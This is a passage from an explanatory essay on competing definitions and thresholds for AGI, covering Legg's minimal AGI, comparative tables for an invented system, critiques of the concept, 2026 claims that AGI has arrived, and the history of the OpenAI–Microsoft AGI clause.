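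To apply the definition, Legg would first collect a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which researchers know how well people typically perform. A system that fails any of them is not a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task that it can't do, and might examine its inner workings. If the team found nothing after a few months, Legg would accept the system as a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

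The search is useful because even a large set of tasks can miss rare failures. If a system passed 3,000 tasks chosen at random from everything people do, we could be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than one task in 1,000, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. But those failures could still include something important, and nobody knows how to draw a random sample of everything people do. A team that looks for weaknesses on purpose should find them sooner than random testing would.

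In December 2025, Legg thought AI systems were still poor at learning new skills over a long period. He thought they could also misjudge which of two cars in a picture was larger when the larger one was further away, or miscount the lines that meet at one point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these faults.

The next stage, full AGI, covers everything human minds can do, including inventing a new theory of physics or composing a great symphony. The Decoder reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He said minimal AGI would not necessarily transform the world, because the typical person is not an Einstein or a Mozart.

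Legg has not always worded the definition the same way. Marcus quotes a social media post in which Legg required a system to beat "typical human performance" on "virtually all" of the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The podcast version allows no failures, but it only requires that the system can do the tasks, not that it beat typical performance. Marcus complains that the post "dramatically moves the goal posts" compared with how he and Legg had discussed the term in public the year before. Legg says that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often just using different definitions.

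### One system under five thresholds

Minimal AGI is one of five lower thresholds that researchers have proposed or that follow from their scales:

1. **An unskilled person.** Morris and colleagues rate a system as Emerging AGI if it at least equals an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks.
2. **The median skilled adult.** They rate it as Competent AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile of people with the relevant skill on most tasks.
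3. **The median of a representative sample.** Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median adult with a secondary education on all ten of their faculties. They don't call such a system an AGI.
4. **A well-educated adult.** Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 points out of 100 on their list of abilities.
5. **Minimal AGI.** Legg requires that nobody can find an ordinary mental task at which the system fails.

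Here is an invented system. To keep the comparison simple, all five thresholds use the same ten abilities.

| Ability | Percentile among skilled adults | Percentile in a representative sample | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 95 | 99 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 98 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 85 | 93 | 10 |
| Solving new puzzles | 70 | 80 | 8 |
| Planning | 60 | 70 | 7 |
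| Understanding other people | 60 | 65 | 8 |
| Understanding speech | 55 | 60 | 8 |
| Using a computer | 52 | 62 | 7 |
| Interpreting pictures | 40 | 52 | 6 |
| Learning over several weeks | 20 | 30 | 2 |

The system at least matches an unskilled person on everything except learning. It fails at two ordinary tasks, remembering corrections for a week and counting the lines in diagrams.

Now suppose its developers fix its memory for corrections, which raises its learning to the 35th percentile among skilled adults and the 55th in the sample, and earns it 6 points. Then they fix its trouble with diagrams, which doesn't change its other results, and a team searches for months without finding another ordinary task it can't do.

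| Threshold | Original system | After the first fix | After both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled person | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Median skilled adult | Pass if 80% of tasks is enough | Same | Same |
| Median of the sample | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Well-educated adult | Fail (76) | Fail (80) | Fail (80) |
| Minimal AGI | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A system can therefore meet either threshold without meeting the other. If "most" means 80% of tasks, the original system is a Competent AGI even though it learns worse than most people in the sample. If "most" means 90%, the final system is a minimal AGI but not a Competent one. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, wrote that Competent AGI probably corresponds best to his earlier definition. The two can still give different results because Competent AGI compares a system with skilled people and allows some exceptions, while minimal AGI compares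 it with typical people and allows none.

Even two thresholds based on the median person can give different results. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* describes AGI as reaching the human median on most cognitive tasks, according to *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese article by AI寒武纪. The original system meets that threshold because it is above the median on nine of ten abilities, but it fails Burnell and colleagues' stricter requirement of all ten. Legg co-authored both papers.

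### The choices behind any threshold

Morris and colleagues noted that Legg's earlier definition didn't specify which tasks or which people to use. Choosing the people also means deciding whether the standard is one person or the combined skill of many. Nobody reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. A good accountant usually can't translate Finnish, read an X-ray or write a fugue, so Competent AGI requires more breadth than any person has.

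Suppose there are 100 specialist fields and a typical professional is good at two of them. A system at the 40th percentile of specialists in all 100 fields would have far broader skills than anyone alive. "Levels of AGI" would still classify it as only Emerging, because it is below the median in every field.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this result by testing abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and they reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills. They call their target human-level AI and distinguish it from economy-level AI. OpenAI's charter sets an economy-level standard because it refers to most economically valuable work. Legg's full AGI does too, since no one person has had the abilities of both Einstein and Mozart. Superintelligence is a higher standard still. According to AI寒武纪, *From AGI to ASI* reserves that word for a system that could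 outdo, in almost every field, tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

The choice of tasks affects which weaknesses matter. A threshold based on paid work can miss artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which, as Morris and colleagues point out, may have no well-defined economic value. Legg objects that developers could meet a threshold based on a fixed checklist with a system that still can't do basic things almost anybody can, so he adds the open-ended search.

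A threshold for basic general competence must also set how often a system may make mistakes. Suppose a system tries 1,000 ordinary tasks once each, with a 99.9% chance of success at each. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of completing them all without a mistake. Very few people would manage it either, because they sometimes misread signs and miscount their change. A fairer rule would be to repeat each task many times and compare the system's error rate with people's. Miscounting one time in 50, on a task where people miscount one time in 40, would then be a normal slip, while failing every time on one kind of diagram would show that the system lacks an ability.

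Researchers also disagree about learning after deployment. Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, describes an AGI as a system that can learn to do as wide a range of tasks as a person. Legg gives the example of a new job, where nobody expects you to know everything on the first day but you do have to learn it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, by contrast, counted a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt as learning. Morris and colleagues put the word "learn" in quotation marks when they describe this claim, and what a model learns this way is normally lost when the session ends. A threshold that includes learning therefore needs to specify how long the learning must last. Legg suggests that a system could store new information in something like a memory of events and later train it into the underlying model.

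Most recent definitions do not require a body, although the coffee test and Marcus's kitchen task do. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI. They accept that a system might need a body to gain the knowledge of the world that some mental tasks depend on. In that case, a system without a body would fail those tasks, so a separate physical requirement would be unnecessary.

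Seeing and hearing are harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Yet they give 20 of their 100 points to processing sights and sounds, so a system that receives only text can score at most 80, however well it thinks.

### People who lack a listed ability

Some people would also lose points on these lists. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and he scored above average on an intelligence test. On Hendrycks and colleagues' list, he would earn few if any of the 10 points for long-term memory storage, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

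A blind person would lose about 16 points unless testers adapted the tasks: 10 for visual processing, 4 for remembering images and video, and 2 for puzzles in picture form. Musser notes in the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people with brain damage can lose even the ability to understand or speak words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

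These cases support an argument against strict thresholds. If someone can lack an ability and still have general intelligence, then general intelligence does not require that ability. Some people lack lasting memory, sight, hearing or language and still have general intelligence, and perhaps the same is true of every ability on the lists. A system's failure at one of them therefore can't prove that it lacks general intelligence. This argument counts against any rule that disqualifies a system for a single weakness, including a requirement to be above the median on all ten faculties.

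It also creates a difficulty for Legg, who wants to keep the bar low enough for ordinary people to meet. Suppose 99% of people can do each of 1,000 typical tasks. If the failures were unrelated, a person's chance of being able to do all 1,000 would be 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Real failures cluster, so the true chance would be higher. But most people have something they can't do that others find easy, such as recognising faces or reading a map, and a team with months to look would probably find it.

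One reply is that these cases only rule out requiring any particular ability. People can manage without sight or without new memories, but that doesn't show that someone could lack most of the abilities on the list and still be generally competent. A threshold could require, say, a good level in eight of the ten abilities, without naming which eight. This rule would accept Molaison, and a blind person who had the other abilities, but it would reject GPT-5, which scored 70% or more on only four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. The cases give a reason to overlook GPT-5's zero for memory, but not its low scores for vision, working memory and several other abilities.

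Someone might also object that Molaison is a poor comparison because he had learned normally for 27 years before his operation. Lasting memory could be necessary to become intelligent but not to remain so. But a language model also acquires its knowledge during training, before developers freeze it and people use it. A defender of current models can therefore ask why Molaison's earlier learning should count if a model's training doesn't.

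A third reply is that Legg's threshold is meant to mark the point in history at which AI joins the same broad category as human intelligence. It therefore makes sense to compare AI with what people can typically do, and Legg does not claim that every intelligent person would pass his test. There are also practical reasons for this comparison. Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life, and an employer has good reason to worry about a system that can't remember what happened last week, whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent.

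Finally, evidence about which abilities people can do without may not apply to machines. In people, an injury can remove one ability and leave the others largely intact. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models. If so, a model's failure at one listed ability might reflect a wider weakness. Testers can check this by seeing whether the model also fails at other tasks that depend on the same ability.

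On balance, the counterexamples show that no single ability is essential to general intelligence. They do not settle whether a system lacking one ability has enough of the others, which is the harder question for present models.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the best-known early claim that AGI already exists in their 2023 essay. Agüera y Arcas repeated it to Musser in September 2026, saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general though barely articulate.

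Developers train language models to predict the next word of a text. Doing this well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, even though the task looks narrow. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it can do an open-ended range of other things. The 2023 essay relied on the fact that models could do tasks nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas adds that today's models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

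Much of his disagreement with Morris and colleagues is about the name, because they would place the same models at the Emerging AGI level. The substantive dispute is whether a system that attempts almost everything but is often wrong has general competence. There is also some reason to doubt that skill with language extends to every other kind of task, since the models of 2025 did much worse on matrix puzzles presented in pictures than in words.

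In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They point out that we don't expect a generally intelligent person to know every subject or never make mistakes, and they think we should judge machines by the same standard. This is a good reason not to require perfection, but it doesn't establish how much breadth is enough. People who share the premise can still disagree about whether a system that does advanced mathematics but can't learn from last week's work has general intelligence.

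Company leaders' claims in September 2026 were vaguer. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In another interview, he said more directly that he personally thought "we're there".

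The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also announced that AGI had arrived, gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which publishes a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. It found strong evidence on some and none on others. On the Turing test, for example, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

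Astra's scores were also uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest mathematics problems in FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. One test in the comparison comes from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Like the rule of eight abilities out of ten, their test allows failure on any two.

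The society cautions that a claim of AGI has to be about one system, or else a company could add together the best results of several. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had written the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The work is evidence of the internal model's abilities, but it doesn't show that Astra could have written the proof.

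Two veterans of AGI research told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, said that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, have read less and learn better. Bach's objection is about how efficiently the models learn, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Someone who judges a system only by what it can do would not accept this as a reason to deny that the models are generally intelligent.

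Ben Goertzel, who worked with Legg when the term AGI was new, had been using Astra and said that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Taken literally, the first complaint sets a high bar, because a system that could do everything an accomplished researcher does would be well past minimal AGI. The lack of creativity is a better objection, but it matters more for full AGI than for a basic level, since many people never produce a strikingly original idea.

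Google DeepMind still placed AGI in the future. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that on 16 September the company said AGI was close and opened an institute to study what should follow it. People who think AGI has arrived and people who think it hasn't yet are often looking at the same results. They disagree mainly over whether a few serious weaknesses should outweigh many strengths.

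### Rejecting the line or the concept

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They wrote that the shared name makes people who want quite different things seem to agree, and that it can make a choice of values, such as whose needs AI should serve, look like a technical matter. They wanted researchers to pursue a variety of more specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

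Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, raised a different objection in *Science* in 2024. Many people in AI speak of intelligence as if it were a single quantity that a machine could keep gaining, whereas cognitive scientists, as Mitchell describes them, tend to see human intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suit our way of living. On this view, there is no single scale on which a quite different kind of system must pass through "human level" as it improves.

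Goertzel concedes part of this, even though he has spent decades trying to build AGI. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser. Siegler goes further and calls AGI a marketing term.

Legg accepts that a single dimension is not enough. He says a system may be superhuman at some things and fragile at others, and people who don't know its strengths and weaknesses will misjudge its uses and risks. He and his colleagues gave the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. Two systems could reach the same threshold and still differ in this way. He still defends the name, because researchers needed a way to distinguish a system that can do many things from an impressive but narrow one such as AlphaFold.

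Mitchell's objection is strong against any claim that one number captures intelligence, and the disagreements among the five thresholds support it. The objection is weaker against a threshold that states its tasks and comparison group, since such a threshold need not describe a natural boundary. The voting age doesn't mark a sudden change in people's judgement either, but it is useful because everyone can tell who has reached it. None of the AGI thresholds is yet this easy to check, which causes trouble when money depends on them.

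### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would therefore lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which includes no test for AGI.

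OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that this may have given OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, which was said to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI had reason to want a lower bar than Microsoft did, so a vague definition benefited whichever company could interpret it.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete version from the companies' 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it is a different measure. A narrow system that chose advertisements very well might earn $100 billion, while a system with general competence might never earn it if competitors sold something equally good at a low price.

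The companies changed the arrangement on 28 October 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not specify a test for the panel to use. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. But several other terms still depended on the panel's decision, and in February 2026 the two companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

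A second agreement followed on 27 April 2026, and these are the current terms as Microsoft (2026) lists them, next to the earlier ones:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
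| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Microsoft's cloud only until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud provider |

The October terms also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On its earnings call the next day, Microsoft described its share of revenue and its exclusive rights as lasting "until AGI or through 2030".

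Suppose that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were $5 billion a year. Under the October terms, a panel that used the unskilled-person threshold might have ended them at once, while one that waited for 100 points on a well-educated adult's abilities might have let them run for years. Each year of difference would have been worth $5 billion to one company or the other. Under the April terms, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the payments, which continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

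Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Brockman confirmed in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. The two companies had replaced a threshold that nobody could measure with dates and a maximum payment, so by the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, his company could say that AGI had arrived without changing what it owed Microsoft.
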